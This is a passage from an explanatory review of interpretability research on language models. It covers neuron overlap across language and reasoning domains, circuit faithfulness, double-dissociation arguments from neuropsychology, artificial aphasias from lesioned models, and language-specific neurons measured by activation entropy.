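| Language | 8 | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 points | 0.5 points |
| Formal reasoning | 20 | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 points | 3.0 points |
| Physical reasoning | 9 | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 points | 4.1 points |
| Social reasoning | 9 | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 points | 2.0 points |

Language is the most separate domain by both measures. The evidence is weakest for social reasoning, where the difference between the two accuracy losses is not statistically significant (p = 0.074). Formal reasoning dominates the overall averages because it supplies 190 of the 290 within-domain task pairs. If all four domains were weighted equally, the average within-domain overlap would be about 11 percent and the accuracy loss about 19 points.

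The size of the losses also depends heavily on the kind of ablation. Substituting an activation from the alternative version pushes the model toward the wrong answer as well as removing information. Han and colleagues repeated the experiment in Qwen2.5-32B with two gentler substitutes, average values and zeros. On formal reasoning, the within-domain loss was 32.9 points with activations from the alternative version, 8.0 with average values and 6.2 with zeros. On physical reasoning, the corresponding losses were 14.9, 1.8 and 3.7 points.

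All three methods did more damage within a domain than outside it, so the evidence for separability still holds. The evidence that the model needs these neurons is weaker than the headline figures suggest, because the model gets most answers right without them, although they carry information that can decide the answer.

In one free-form test, the researchers asked Qwen2.5-32B how a rubber band left in a hot car would differ from one kept at room temperature. They set the top 5 percent of neurons for one domain to zero while the model wrote its answer. With the language neurons zeroed, the model still described a weaker band that returned less fully to its original length, but made errors such as "entangment". With the physical reasoning neurons zeroed, it wrote grammatical sentences but got the physics wrong. The damage was much milder than when AlKhamissi and colleagues zeroed coordinates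 of the residual stream, which produced gibberish, but this test is only a single example.

### Vocabulary, templates and answers

Tasks in one domain also use similar words. Physical problems mention objects and materials, for instance, while social ones mention people and feelings. A model might use the same neurons for two tasks because of this shared vocabulary, even if it doesn't reason about them in the same way.

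Han and colleagues tested whether prompt similarity could explain the neuron overlap between tasks, using four measures that ranged from word counts to a model that compares the meanings of sentences. Clustering the tasks by these measures gave adjusted Rand indices between 0.04 and 0.39, well below the 0.78 from neuron overlap. Belonging to the same domain also predicted neuron overlap after they controlled for each measure. However, the effect of domain was much smaller with the sentence model (a standardized coefficient of 0.14, compared with 0.38 to 0.47 for the other three). A good part of the overlap may therefore reflect the content of the prompts.

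They also ran the analysis on the smallest GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters. It solved 77 percent of the language pairs but only 3 to 9 percent of the reasoning pairs, because it usually preferred the same answer for both versions. Overlap within domains was still 2.7 times the overlap across domains, but nearly all of the difference came from the language tasks. Without them, the ratio fell to 1.6 and was barely significant.

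The datasets and the method therefore don't produce four groups automatically. Han and colleagues also conclude that the groups depend on a model's ability to do the tasks, which is harder to establish from this comparison because GPT-2 differs from the other models in size and training as well as ability. It also has only about 37,000 feed-forward neurons, so 0.1 percent of them is about 37, and overlaps between such small sets are noisy.

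A prompt's sentence template can affect which circuit is found more than its vocabulary does. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, gave small models the same task in different templates. On subject-verb agreement, the circuits in GPT-2 fell into two groups according to the template, with almost no overlap between the groups. Seven of the nine physical tasks of Han and colleagues share one template, with two solved examples followed by a new case, which could increase the overlap between the neurons those tasks use. A shared template can't explain why arithmetic and computer code, which look very different on the page, share many more neurons with each other than either does with physical reasoning.

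The similarity controls also don't account for similarity between the answers. Arithmetic problems end in numbers and emotion problems in words for feelings, and the researchers scored neurons just before the model answered. Some of the shared neurons might therefore only make number words more likely. Several of the code tasks have answers such as "apple", which is some evidence against this as a general explanation, but comparing tasks with the same kind of answer would be a better test.

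### What a domain consists of

With an overlap of 12.9 percent, two tasks from the same domain share about 229 of their top 1,000 neurons. The "language neurons" are therefore a collection of partly overlapping sets, and most of the neurons important for subject-verb agreement, for example, are probably not important for other language tasks.

A domain might still have a common core of neurons, but pairwise overlaps can't show whether it does. If each pair among three tasks shares 229 neurons, all three tasks may share the same 229, which would be something like a central language group. Each pair may instead share a different 229, so that the tasks overlap only in pairs and no neuron belongs to all three sets. The grammar results of Kryvosheieva and colleagues are closer to the second case because no unit served every phenomenon, although the study ranked units by response instead of contribution.

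Other work has found neurons specific to single tasks. *Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning* (2026) identified the top 0.5 percent of neurons for each of seven tasks, then excluded those influential in all seven. In four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, ablating the remaining neurons for a task lowered accuracy on that task and left accuracy on the others largely unchanged. So a model may have some neurons that matter for many tasks, some for a group of related tasks and some mainly for one.

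This doesn't rule out specialist processors, since Baars allowed processors to contain smaller ones. But that nesting would require cohesive groups at each level, and average overlaps don't show that such groups exist.

It is also unclear how low 12.9 percent is, because a method may select different neurons for the same task each time. Kryvosheieva and colleagues checked for this by splitting their data, but Han and colleagues report no such check. *SelectInfer* (2026), which ranked neurons only by activity, found that different batches of prompts from one task shared 59 to 70 percent of their most active neurons.

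Circuits can be much less stable. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) ran 330 searches of GPT-2 for the circuit behind a single task, using different settings. The searches selected 464 connections at least once, but only seven appeared in more than 80 percent of the circuits. If attribution patching is also unstable, two tasks from the same domain may have more in common than the measured overlap suggests.

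### Circuits for the form and the use of language

Hanna and colleagues studied five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters and divided their tasks differently. Five "formal" tasks concern the form of language, such as agreement and plurals, and five "functional" tasks concern its use, such as tracking which object is in which box or naming a country's capital. ("Formal" here is unrelated to the formal reasoning of Han and colleagues.)

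Their circuits consist of attention heads (the parallel parts of an attention layer), whole feed-forward layers, and the connections between them. Each connection, or edge, carries the output of one component to a later one. Because the residual stream is a sum, an experimenter can corrupt one term and leave the rest intact.

For each task, Hanna and colleagues scored the edges with the averaged form of attribution patching. They then looked for the smallest set of top-scoring edges that reproduced at least 85 percent of the model's performance when they replaced everything outside the set with values from a corrupted input. They called this share faithfulness:

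F = (circuit's performance − corrupted model's performance) / (full model's performance − corrupted model's performance)

The circuits for different tasks shared few edges, and the overlap was roughly the same for all kinds of pairs. The median Jaccard index was 0.15 for pairs of formal tasks and 0.11 for both pairs of functional tasks and mixed pairs. Clustering the circuits by overlap didn't separate formal from functional tasks. The highest overlap, 0.43, was between naming a country's capital and naming the country that a capital belongs to.

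Functional tasks are presented as text, so their circuits might include the components that process language. Hanna and colleagues tested this in Llama 3 8B with two tasks that contain no language: simple sums and repeating a random token. The circuits for these tasks still had an average overlap of 0.09 with those for the formal tasks. All the circuits included every feed-forward layer, but removing the edges they all shared reduced the median overlap only from 0.11 to 0.10.

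The result changed when they used cross-task faithfulness, which measures how well the circuit for one task performs another when everything outside the circuit is corrupted. The median was 0.11 between two formal tasks and 0.14 between two functional tasks, but only 0.01 or 0.05 between tasks from different groups, depending on which group the circuit came from. Clustering by this measure put all five formal tasks together.

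These numbers are small. Suppose the full model gives plural verbs 80 points more probability than singular ones after "The keys on the cabinet", and 80 points less when the input is corrupted to "The key". A circuit with a faithfulness of 0.11 would still give singular verbs about 62 points more probability than plural ones. The typical formal circuit thus fails at other formal tasks, though less completely than at functional ones. Some pairs did much better than the median, and the clustering uses the whole pattern of results.

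### Why overlap and performance differ

Measures of overlap count every shared component equally, but a few components may account for most of a circuit's performance. In the 2024 paper, Hanna and colleagues found that GPT-2's circuit for naming categories (diamonds are gems) shared many components with its circuit for naming countries from their capitals, with a Jaccard index of 0.58. The category circuit reached a faithfulness of 0.61 on the country task, but the country circuit reached only 0.2 on the category task, a difference that no symmetric measure of overlap can capture.

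A shared component may also do different things in different tasks. *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models* (Mohapatra and Bassett, 2026) gave models a list of facts about which points in a graph were connected, with an instruction to report one of the facts. Changing an early activation vector in Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-14B made the models report a different fact, although the written instruction stayed the same. The same attention heads then responded to the new fact and affected later heads differently. Counting the components that both tasks use would include these heads but would not show that their role had changed.

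### Comparing the two studies

The studies' results conflict less than their conclusions do. Han and colleagues point out that "functional" covers several abilities that rely on different brain networks. Tracking objects, comparing years and recalling capitals might each use different neurons. If so, the low overlap among functional tasks is not evidence against four domains.

The overlap between language tasks was modest in both studies, about 10 percent in one and 15 percent in the other. The studies differ in how much language shares with everything else. Han and colleagues found that it shared 1 percent of neurons, while Hanna and colleagues found that it shared 11 percent of edges.

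Part of this gap may come from the size of the components. A feed-forward layer contains thousands of neurons but counts as one node in a circuit. Two tasks that use different neurons in the layer can therefore share all its edges. Hanna and colleagues repeated their analysis with single coordinates of the vectors that components add to the residual stream. Overlap became low for nearly all pairs of tasks, and the division in cross-task faithfulness became clearer. This only partly tests the explanation, because these coordinates, which Hanna and colleagues call neurons, are not the hidden neurons that Han and colleagues ranked.

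Han and colleagues varied the threshold and showed that it matters too. The first two columns of numbers below are averages over their six models, and the last two are accuracy losses in Qwen2.5-32B.

| Neurons selected per task | Overlap within domains | Overlap across domains | Accuracy lost within domains | Accuracy lost in other domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 12.8% | 2.4% | 15.0 points | 1.2 points |
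| 0.1% | 12.9% | 3.0% | 18.3 points | 2.0 points |
| 1% | 9.8% | 4.7% | 29.0 points | 6.2 points |
| 5% | 14.1% | 10.2% | 43.0 points | 16.6 points |

As the sets grow, the ratio of within-domain to cross-domain overlap falls from 5.4 to 1.4. Some of this drop occurs because larger sets drawn from the same pool overlap more by chance. But two random sets, each containing 5 percent of the neurons, would have a Jaccard index of only about 2.6 percent, so the 10.2 percent across domains is mostly real sharing. Hanna and colleagues' circuits contained between 0.7 and 3 percent of a model's edges on average, depending on the task. At similar percentages, the neuron results also show a much weaker division between domains.

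Model size is a third possible explanation, but there is little evidence on it. The ratio doesn't rise with size among the six models Han and colleagues tested. It is 3.5 at 24 billion parameters, 5.9 in one of the 32-billion models and 4.3 at 123 billion. They tested no model between GPT-2 and 24 billion parameters, and all five models that Hanna and colleagues tested fall in that range. Different language tasks are an unlikely explanation, because both studies used agreement, word categories and plurals of made-up words.

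Neither team applied both measures to the same models, so the remaining explanations are still open. The threshold results suggest that the findings are compatible, because domains differ most in their few most influential neurons, and cross-task faithfulness gives such components more weight than a simple count does. Language and reasoning share many more of the less influential components.

### Modules without preset domains

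Both studies began with domains that researchers had chosen. In *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) instead started with a mixed collection of instructions and let an algorithm jointly divide neurons and texts into groups. They used three Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters.

The algorithm searches for modules, each pairing a group of neurons with a group of texts on which those neurons are unusually active. It first rescales the activations so that no neuron dominates just because its values are large. It then moves neurons and texts between modules, one at a time, to increase the average activation of neurons on the texts in their own module, multiplied by a balance score that penalizes very small modules. The researchers choose the number of modules, from 5 to 20.

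The resulting modules had recognizable subjects, such as programming, mathematics and writing. With 20 modules instead of 10, writing split into creative, formal and professional writing. In the 7-billion-parameter model with 15 modules, a simple classifier used each module's average activity to identify a text's category with 82 percent accuracy, compared with 79 percent for modules found by K-means, a standard clustering method.

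The algorithm assigns every neuron to exactly one module, so the lack of overlap is an assumption of the method. Yu and colleagues call this a simplification that captures each neuron's primary function, and they allow that a neuron may have others. In their heat map, each group of neurons is most active on its own texts, which is the pattern the algorithm was built to maximize. They also grouped neurons by activity without removing any to test the effect, so the modules may track the subject of a text and reveal little about which neurons produce the model's output.

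The study does show that a division resembling human subjects can emerge without labels. *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities* also found clusters with distinct patterns of skills, but compared them to the distributed organization of bird and small mammal brains. It concludes that language models lack the highly localized specialization of some biological systems.

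### Interference and energy cost

Han and colleagues argue that saving energy can't explain why training separated language from reasoning in the models they studied, because nothing in a language model's training penalizes the number of active neurons. Saving energy is one explanation for specialization in brains, since neural activity uses a lot of energy and a brain that uses a small set of neurons for each kind of task keeps most of the others quiet. If the groups Han and colleagues found are real, specialization doesn't require a penalty on neural activity, though the need to save energy may still have contributed to it in brains.

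The proposed cause of this separation is interference. To predict the next word near the end of a detective novel, a model may have to eliminate suspects, infer motives and work out whether a bullet could have come through the window, while also parsing the sentence. If the same neurons represented all of this, the representations might corrupt one another. Mixing could also hinder learning, since an update that improves physical reasoning might damage the information the model stores about people. Separate neurons would reduce both problems.

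The data fit this explanation but hardly test it, because a simpler one predicts the same result. Language has to operate alongside every kind of reasoning, so one might expect the pressure for separation to be strongest there, and language does overlap least with other domains. But a neuron that helps choose between "is" and "are" may just be useless for adding numbers, in which case training would produce different neurons for the two tasks without any conflict between them.

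Han and colleagues cite earlier convolutional networks, a type used for images, that developed separate parts for faces and objects when researchers trained them on both. This shows that training can produce specialization, but not that interference caused it. Han and colleagues studied only finished models, so they did not test this directly. A direct test would vary how often two kinds of reasoning occur together in the training text and measure whether the neurons for each separate more when the two occur together more often.

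## What a double dissociation proves about separate parts

Language and formal reasoning show a double dissociation in the models that Han and colleagues studied. Neuropsychologists have long treated this pattern as their best evidence that the mind has separate parts. But they have argued for decades about how much it proves, partly by damaging artificial networks far smaller than today's language models.

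### The argument, step by step

The psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber introduced the idea in 1955, as Davies explains in *Double Dissociation* (2010). Damage to the temporal lobes makes it harder for people to tell things apart by sight. Teuber pointed out that even if their sense of touch is intact, this may only mean that vision is more easily disturbed. Better evidence would be damage somewhere else that impairs touch and leaves vision alone. The full argument has four steps:

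1. Damage to part A impairs task 1 but spares task 2.
2. Damage to part B impairs task 2 but spares task 1.
3. So each task depends on something that the other can do without.
4. So separate systems carry out the two tasks.

Two patients with memory problems show what the second step adds. After surgeons removed parts of both his temporal lobes, HM could still repeat six digits but could not store new events in long-term memory. This fitted the leading theory of the 1960s, in which information reaches long-term memory only through short-term memory. On this theory, long-term memory needs everything short-term memory needs plus something more, and HM had lost the extra part.

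Under that theory, nobody could lose short-term memory and still form long-term memories. But KF, who had a severe head injury, could recall only the first of two digits yet learned pairs of words normally. When the neuropsychologist Tim Shallice first heard about KF, he called the case "theoretically impossible".

A single dissociation may also arise because one task is harder than the other. Shallice gives the example of a patient who can read common words but not rare ones, which is no reason to believe in a separate system for rare words.

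Two opposite dissociations can arise even when a single system performs both tasks. Suppose the system scores 90 percent on task 1 and 70 percent on task 2 with mild damage, and 20 and 40 percent with severe damage. The patient with mild damage then does better on task 1 than on task 2, and the patient with severe damage does the reverse, although they differ only in how much damage they have. Shallice therefore also required that patient A do better than patient B on one task and that B do better than A on the other. The example fails this test because the patient with mild damage does better on both tasks. A single system that only gets worse with damage can never meet the requirement, however much the tasks differ in difficulty.

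The Theory of Mind localizer failed a version of this test in experiments by Jamaa and colleagues, where removing the arithmetic units did more harm to Theory of Mind scores.

### What the last step assumes

The third step already assumes that patients had the same mental organization before their injuries, and that damage only removes components, without creating new ones or reorganizing the rest. Language models satisfy the first assumption better than patients do, since researchers can damage copies of one model. A model with fixed weights also can't reorganize after damage. But intact layers can still fail when they receive unfamiliar input from the damaged part.

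The fourth step needs a stronger premise, that A and B each serve only one of the tasks. Davies describes a system in which two modules take part in both tasks, but task 1 relies more on one module and task 2 on the other. Partial damage to each module then produces a double dissociation, although neither module serves only one task.

Shallice gave an example of a double dissociation in a system without modules. One person has a blind patch 15 degrees from the centre of vision but sees perfectly at 9 degrees, and another has the reverse. Their deficits form a double dissociation, but the two places are different regions of one continuous map of the visual field.

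### Crossed deficits in a small reading network

Plaut and Shallice (1993), in *Deep Dyslexia*, trained an artificial network to read 20 concrete words, such as "tart", and 20 abstract words, such as "tact". Signals passed along a direct pathway from units for letters, through ten intermediate units, to units for features of meaning, such as being edible. The meaning units also exchanged signals with ten "clean-up" units, which pulled an inaccurate pattern towards the nearest meaning the network had learned. Another network turned the meaning into a pronunciation. Following earlier theories, Plaut and Shallice gave concrete words more features of meaning than abstract ones.

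They then removed a random share of the connections at one site at a time, repeating this 50 times for each combination of site and severity. The table shows three of the results.

| Connections removed | Concrete words correct | Abstract words correct |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of those from letters to intermediate units | 52.7% | 25.4% |
| 25% of those from meaning to clean-up units | 71.4% | 71.2% |
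| 70% of those from meaning to clean-up units | 28.4% | 42.7% |

The lesions in the top and bottom rows meet Shallice's requirement, because the network read concrete words better after one lesion and abstract words better after the other. Real patients show similar patterns. In *Connectionist Neuropsychology* (2005), Bullinaria reports that one patient read 67 percent of concrete words and 13 percent of abstract ones, while another read 36 percent and 55 percent.

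The whole network takes part in reading both concrete and abstract words, so it has no separate system for either, though the standard argument would infer one for each. Concrete words have many features, so the clean-up units can restore their meaning even from a garbled version. Abstract words have fewer features and depend more on an accurate direct pathway, so damage to that pathway hurts them more. Severe damage to the clean-up connections hurts concrete words more, because they relied on clean-up, while the direct pathway can still handle many abstract words.

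Plaut and Shallice checked this explanation in the undamaged network. As it predicts, concrete words drove most clean-up units close to their minimum or maximum value, while abstract words tended to leave them near the middle. They also predicted that, before clean-up, the network would organize abstract words by meaning more than it did concrete words, but they found the opposite.

The third step of the argument is right for this network, because the lesions did expose two parts with different roles, one that produces a first approximation and one that corrects it. The fourth step is wrong, because it would be a mistake to name those parts after the words the lesions impaired. Bullinaria regards the remaining disagreement as being about whether to call such pathways "modules".

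Bullinaria also found that very small networks can give misleading results, because a single unit may contribute so much that removing it causes an arbitrary deficit. In larger networks that spread the work over many units, dissociations occurred in only one direction, with items that followed a general rule surviving damage better than exceptions. Opposite deficits returned only when Bullinaria made the exceptions about 30 times as frequent in training and compared particular amounts of two kinds of damage.

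Language models have thousands of neurons in each layer, which should make accidental crossed deficits less common. But this holds only if no single neuron contributes a large share of the total, and some language models depend heavily on a handful of neurons.

### A transistor for Donkey Kong

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tried the methods of neuroscience on a system that engineers already understand completely. They simulated the 3,510-transistor processor of an early Atari games console running Donkey Kong, Space Invaders or Pitfall. They removed one transistor at a time and checked whether each game still started. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors stopped none of the games, removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three, and removing any one of the remaining 385 stopped only one or two.

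Jonas and Kording found that some transistors in a microprocessor were necessary only for Donkey Kong and others only for Space Invaders, which is a double dissociation. They call the conclusion that there is a Donkey Kong transistor "grossly misleading", because the transistors belong to simple circuits, such as ones that add binary digits, which any program can use.

Suppose a transistor matters only when an addition carries a 1 into a certain position, and Donkey Kong is the only one of the three games that does such an addition while starting. The transistor will look specific to Donkey Kong, but a fourth game might need it too. Jonas and Kording think lesions would have revealed more if the processor had repeated one operation instead of running a whole game, which mixes many operations. *Double Dissociation and Isolable Cognitive Processes* had already reported damaging a simple electrical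 system and concluded that double dissociations typically fail to reveal modules even when a system has them.

One safeguard is to test a lesion on tasks that weren't used to find it, as Han and colleagues did. If the effect carries over to tasks with different wording and answers, the lesioned part is less likely to be one that a single task happens to need, like the microprocessor transistors whose removal stopped only Donkey Kong from running. The tasks could still share some general operation, though.

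### The defenders' reply

Davies replies that these examples refute the rule that a double dissociation logically implies separate modules, but that neuropsychology never needed this rule. Shallice himself complained in 1988 that people were treating such explanations "illicitly as almost having the force of a logical inference". Davies treats a double dissociation as ordinary evidence, and separate modules as one explanation that has to compete with others. Critics who show that a single system can produce the pattern also need to ask how often it does.

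An experiment by Plunkett and Bandelow gives a figure. They trained one network to form plurals and past tenses, then damaged it in 13,720 different ways, each time removing a random 1 percent of its connections. By a strict criterion, 126 of the damaged networks lost irregular verbs and kept regular ones, and a single network did the reverse. From this study, Davies puts the probability of a double dissociation in such a system at about 1.3 in a million. Bayes' theorem shows what follows:

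odds of separate systems after the evidence = [P(pattern | separate systems) / P(pattern | single system)] × odds before the evidence

If separate systems produced the pattern in one of every thousand pairs of lesions, finding it would multiply the odds in favour of separate systems by about 770. The one-in-a-thousand rate is made up, and Davies notes that measuring the real rate would require damaging a network with two routes in the same way.

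This calculation applies to lesions chosen at random, but researchers look for unusual patients. *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* attributes the crossed deficits of a single network to the two tails of a bell curve. Anyone who examines enough damaged networks will find cases in both tails, so a double dissociation is much weaker evidence when researchers searched for the lesions that produced it.

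Research on reading gives the defenders some support. Some patients can read regular words and made-up ones but mispronounce exceptions such as "pint", while others can read real words but not made-up ones. The neuropsychologist Max Coltheart explained this with two routes from print to speech, one that looks up whole words and one that applies spelling rules. Other researchers then trained a single network to read both regular words and exceptions, and it got over 97 percent correct. This seemed to make two routes unnecessary.

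But their own explanation of the patients also used a second route, through the meanings of words. In Coltheart's model, only the look-up route can read exceptions, whereas in theirs both routes help read them. Both sides proposed two routes to explain the patients' deficits, but the deficits didn't settle what each route does. Chater, a critic of the general inference, concludes that each case must be judged on its merits and alongside other evidence.

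### Aphasia in language models

Aphasia is a loss of language after brain damage. People with Broca's aphasia speak in halting fragments with little grammar, while those with Wernicke's aphasia speak fluently but make little sense. Two studies from 2026 looked for similar breakdowns in language models.

Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, damaged five models with about a billion parameters each. Each time, they set between 25 and 100 percent of the weights to zero in one attention or feed-forward matrix in a single layer. They collected 112,426 outputs from the damaged models, including descriptions, answers to questions and attempts to repeat phrases. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash, another language model, to check these for 21 symptoms of aphasia.

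Damage to feed-forward layers and damage to attention caused symptoms about equally often (in 59.4 and 56.8 percent of outputs, respectively), but the mix of symptoms differed. Feed-forward damage more often produced vague, formulaic or off-topic text, while attention damage had a relatively greater effect on fluency and the sound structure of words.

Roll and colleagues measured the overall difference by squaring the difference in the rate of each symptom, adding the squares and taking the square root. The result was 3.73 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 2.45 to 5.66), and it rose to 8.05 points when they zeroed whole matrices. The effect is reliable, since it had the same direction in all five models and remained after they matched the lesions for the total number of symptoms. But it is small. Feed-forward damage, for example, increased unclear meaning by only 2.2 points.

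The symptoms also depended on which layers were damaged. Missing function words and word endings were most common after damage to the earliest layers, while problems with sounds and fluency peaked with damage about 60 percent of the way through the model. Damage beyond about 70 percent had almost no effect. In a model with 7 billion parameters, removing a component from a single layer caused no detectable symptoms, so the results for small models may depend on those models having little redundancy.

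These lesions damage parts that engineers designed for different jobs, so their different effects are unsurprising. The study is weaker evidence that training creates separate systems within either kind of layer, and Roll and colleagues describe the differences they found there as speculative.

The models' symptoms also combined differently from those of patients. In expert-annotated texts, 33 pairs of symptoms tended to occur together in human speech, but only three did in the models' output. Fifty of the 306 human texts matched a classical aphasia syndrome, but none of the 255 model texts did. Roll and colleagues conclude that the syndromes probably reflect how the human brain is organized, and are not an inevitable result of damaging any system that uses language.

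### A search for Broca's and Wernicke's aphasia

*Artificial Aphasias* measured whatever symptoms its lesions caused. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) instead searched for lesions that would cause a particular type of aphasia. The researchers trained a classifier on transcripts of people with and without aphasia retelling Cinderella or explaining how to make a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. The classifier also had a category for gibberish that only broken models produce.

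For each of 11 models, the search removed each attention head individually and ranked the heads by how strongly the classifier then detected the target type. It then removed heads cumulatively in that order until the target's probability passed 50 percent, and restored any whose removal was unnecessary. This worked in 54 of 66 combinations of model, story and target. In Llama 2 13B, removing 101 heads reduced the story of Cinderella to fragments, although the model's output still indicated that it knew the story.

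The lesions for the two types overlapped heavily. When a model had both a Broca lesion and a Wernicke lesion for the same story, the two typically shared 54 percent of the heads in the smaller one. Across all such pairs, the lesions shared three times as many heads as expected by chance. When removing a head made an answer more Broca-like, it usually made the answer more Wernicke-like too, with a median rank correlation of 0.93. The researchers call this "densely entangled".

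The lesions' intended effects also failed to carry over to new tasks. The lesions damaged the models' language quite generally, but on other prompts the Broca and Wernicke lesions produced the intended type in only 1 of 184 answers. One would expect this if the search had found combinations of heads that happened to give a Broca-like answer to one prompt. The search kept changing the lesion until the classifier accepted the result, so its success is weak evidence of how common such lesions are.

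The researchers had more success with steering, which means adding a vector to the residual stream while the model generates text. They computed the vector for Broca's aphasia by running the model on the transcripts and subtracting its average activations on healthy speech from its average activations on speech by people with Broca's aphasia. They computed the vector for Wernicke's aphasia the same way. The two vectors pointed in similar directions, with median cosines between 0.79 and 0.90, where 1 would mean the same direction.

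Even so, the two vectors had distinct effects on new prompts. At least one of two experts labelled 44 of 76 answers steered towards Broca's aphasia as Broca-like, compared with 13 of 77 steered towards Wernicke's. At least one expert applied the Wernicke label to 44 of the 77 Wernicke-steered answers and 9 of the 76 Broca-steered ones. This crossed pattern carries over to new tasks, but steering adds something to the model rather than removing a part. The vectors may simply make the model imitate the transcripts, as it could imitate any other style. The result shows that the model represents the difference between two kinds of impaired speech, but it could do this without having two corresponding parts in its own language abilities.

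### Graded, crossed and entangled deficits

A deficit is graded when damage to a part harms two tasks but harms one of them more. The part matters more for that task under that kind of damage, but this may only be because the task is harder. Roll and colleagues found graded differences in both directions, which difficulty alone is unlikely to explain, but both kinds of damage caused much the same symptoms at similar rates.

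Crossed deficits that meet Shallice's requirement rule out a single resource that both tasks draw on. They are evidence for at least two components that contribute unequally to the tasks, unless the deficits come from a few extreme neurons or from a search for extreme cases. They do not show what the components do. Removing neurons that take part in both tasks can still produce a selective deficit if those neurons store several features at once. Calling a component a language system or a reasoning system requires evidence that removing it affects many different tasks of that kind and few others. The groups that Han and colleagues found come closer to this standard than the aphasia lesions do, although the size of their effects depended heavily on the kind of ablation.

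Deficits are entangled when the lesions that cause them share many components, which is evidence against a separate system for each deficit. In the aphasia search, this evidence covers only attention heads, and the method may exaggerate the overlap. If lesioning a head damages any story, that head will rank highly for both types of aphasia and can enter both lesions, even if the model also has more specialized heads. Broca's and Wernicke's aphasia are also categories that doctors developed for human patients, and a model trained on text from many countries might be divided differently, such as into neurons for English and neurons for Chinese.

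## Neurons specific to one natural language

Multilingual models may have some neurons for Chinese and others for English. A neuron specific to Chinese should be active on a recipe or a proof written in Chinese and mostly inactive on English translations of the same texts. AlKhamissi et al. and Han et al. looked for a different division, between language in general and other things, such as gibberish or arithmetic.

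### Language activation probability entropy

Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, introduced the measure that most later work starts from. They counted a neuron as active on a token when its activation was above zero, and measured how often this happened in 100 million tokens of Wikipedia text per language. If pₖ is the neuron's rate in language k, dividing it by the sum of the rates gives a share:

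qₖ = pₖ / (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ)

Language activation probability entropy (LAPE) is the entropy of these shares:

LAPE = −(q₁ ln q₁ + q₂ ln q₂ + … + qₙ ln qₙ)

Suppose a neuron is active on 60 percent of Chinese tokens and on 2 percent of tokens in each of English and French. Dividing each rate by their sum, 0.64, gives shares of about 0.94, 0.03 and 0.03, with an entropy of about 0.28 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). A neuron with equal rates in the three languages would have the maximum entropy of ln 3, or about 1.10 nats.

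Dividing by the sum removes information about how active the neuron is overall. Rates of 0.006, 0.0002 and 0.0002 also give an entropy of 0.28, although such a neuron is almost never active. Tang and colleagues therefore took the 1 percent of neurons with the lowest entropy and also required a neuron's rate in at least one language to exceed the 95th percentile of all rates in the model. In Llama 2 70B, a neuron met the second requirement if it was active on more than 51.5 percent of a language's tokens.

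A neuron can pass both tests without being specific to a single language. For example, rates of 0.60, 0.60 and 0.02 in three languages give an entropy of 0.77, well below the maximum. In Llama 2 70B, Tang and colleagues found about 23,000 language-specific neurons for seven languages, but the counts for each language add up to 34,527, so each neuron is counted for about one and a half languages on average. Chinese and Japanese share roughly a quarter of theirs. English has only 836, while each of the other languages has about 5,000 or 6,000.

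Most of these neurons are near the two ends of the model. The second of its 80 layers has about 7,000, layers 5 to 47 have about 100 each, and the last four have more than 1,000 each. The similarity between the model's internal vectors for translations of the same text follows the opposite pattern, rising quickly in the early layers and falling again towards the end. Tang and colleagues suggest that the first layers turn each language into a shared representation and the last layers turn it back into words. The concentration in the early layers may depend on the model, because *CLaS-Bench* (2026) found that the neurons LAPE selects in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct cluster in layers 24 to 28 of 32.

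### Switching the neurons off and on

Tang and colleagues set each language's neurons to zero in Llama 2 70B and had the model answer general questions in six languages. GPT-4 graded the answers from 1 to 10. The intact model's scores ranged from 2.86 for Japanese to 4.30 for Chinese, and the table shows how much each ablation changed them.

| Neurons set to zero | Chinese | French | Spanish | Vietnamese | Indonesian | Japanese |
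|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | −0.12 | +0.03 | −0.16 | −0.17 | +0.26 | +0.13 |
| Chinese | −1.84 | −0.63 | −0.55 | −0.06 | −0.60 | −0.55 |
| French | −0.61 | −1.69 | −1.22 | −0.69 | −0.57 | −0.10 |
| Spanish | −0.79 | −1.62 | −1.50 | −0.56 | −0.82 | −0.30 |
| Vietnamese | −0.37 | −1.00 | −1.02 | −0.96 | −0.57 | −0.12 |
| Indonesian | −0.63 | −1.09 | −0.84 | −0.49 | −1.32 | −0.06 |
| Japanese | −1.09 | −0.50 | −0.44 | −0.21 | −0.79 | −1.02 |

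Each language's score fell most when its own neurons were turned off, and turning off random neurons had little effect. But the damage often spread to other languages. Turning off the Spanish neurons hurt French almost as much as turning off the French neurons did, and turning off the Vietnamese neurons lowered the Spanish score slightly more than the Vietnamese score. The effects were more selective when Tang and colleagues measured how well the model predicted Wikipedia text.

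In one example, the researchers asked the model in simplified Chinese to describe reaching the summit of Everest. With the neurons for simplified Chinese turned off, the model still answered as a climber on the summit, so it had evidently interpreted the question correctly, but it wrote in a mixture of traditional characters and English.

Switching neurons on had a clearer effect. Llama 2 often replies in English to questions in other languages. When Tang and colleagues raised the Indonesian neurons to their average activation on Indonesian text, the share of Indonesian questions answered in Indonesian rose from 40 to 99 percent. For Vietnamese, the share rose from 60 to 97 percent. The quality of the answers changed by half a point or less in every language. They also asked the model in Spanish for advice on time management, with the Spanish neurons switched off and the Chinese ones switched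 on. The model gave sensible advice in Chinese, so it could read the question without the Spanish neurons.

### Neurons that the entropy misses

The shortage of English neurons is partly an artefact of counting only positive activations, according to *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026). In recent Llama models, the function f turns negative inputs into small negative numbers instead of zero, and these can also differ between languages. The researchers therefore compared each neuron's full distribution of activations between pairs of languages by measuring the area shared by the two curves. They classify a neuron as specific to a language if its activations in that language, positive or negative, hardly overlap with its activations in any other.

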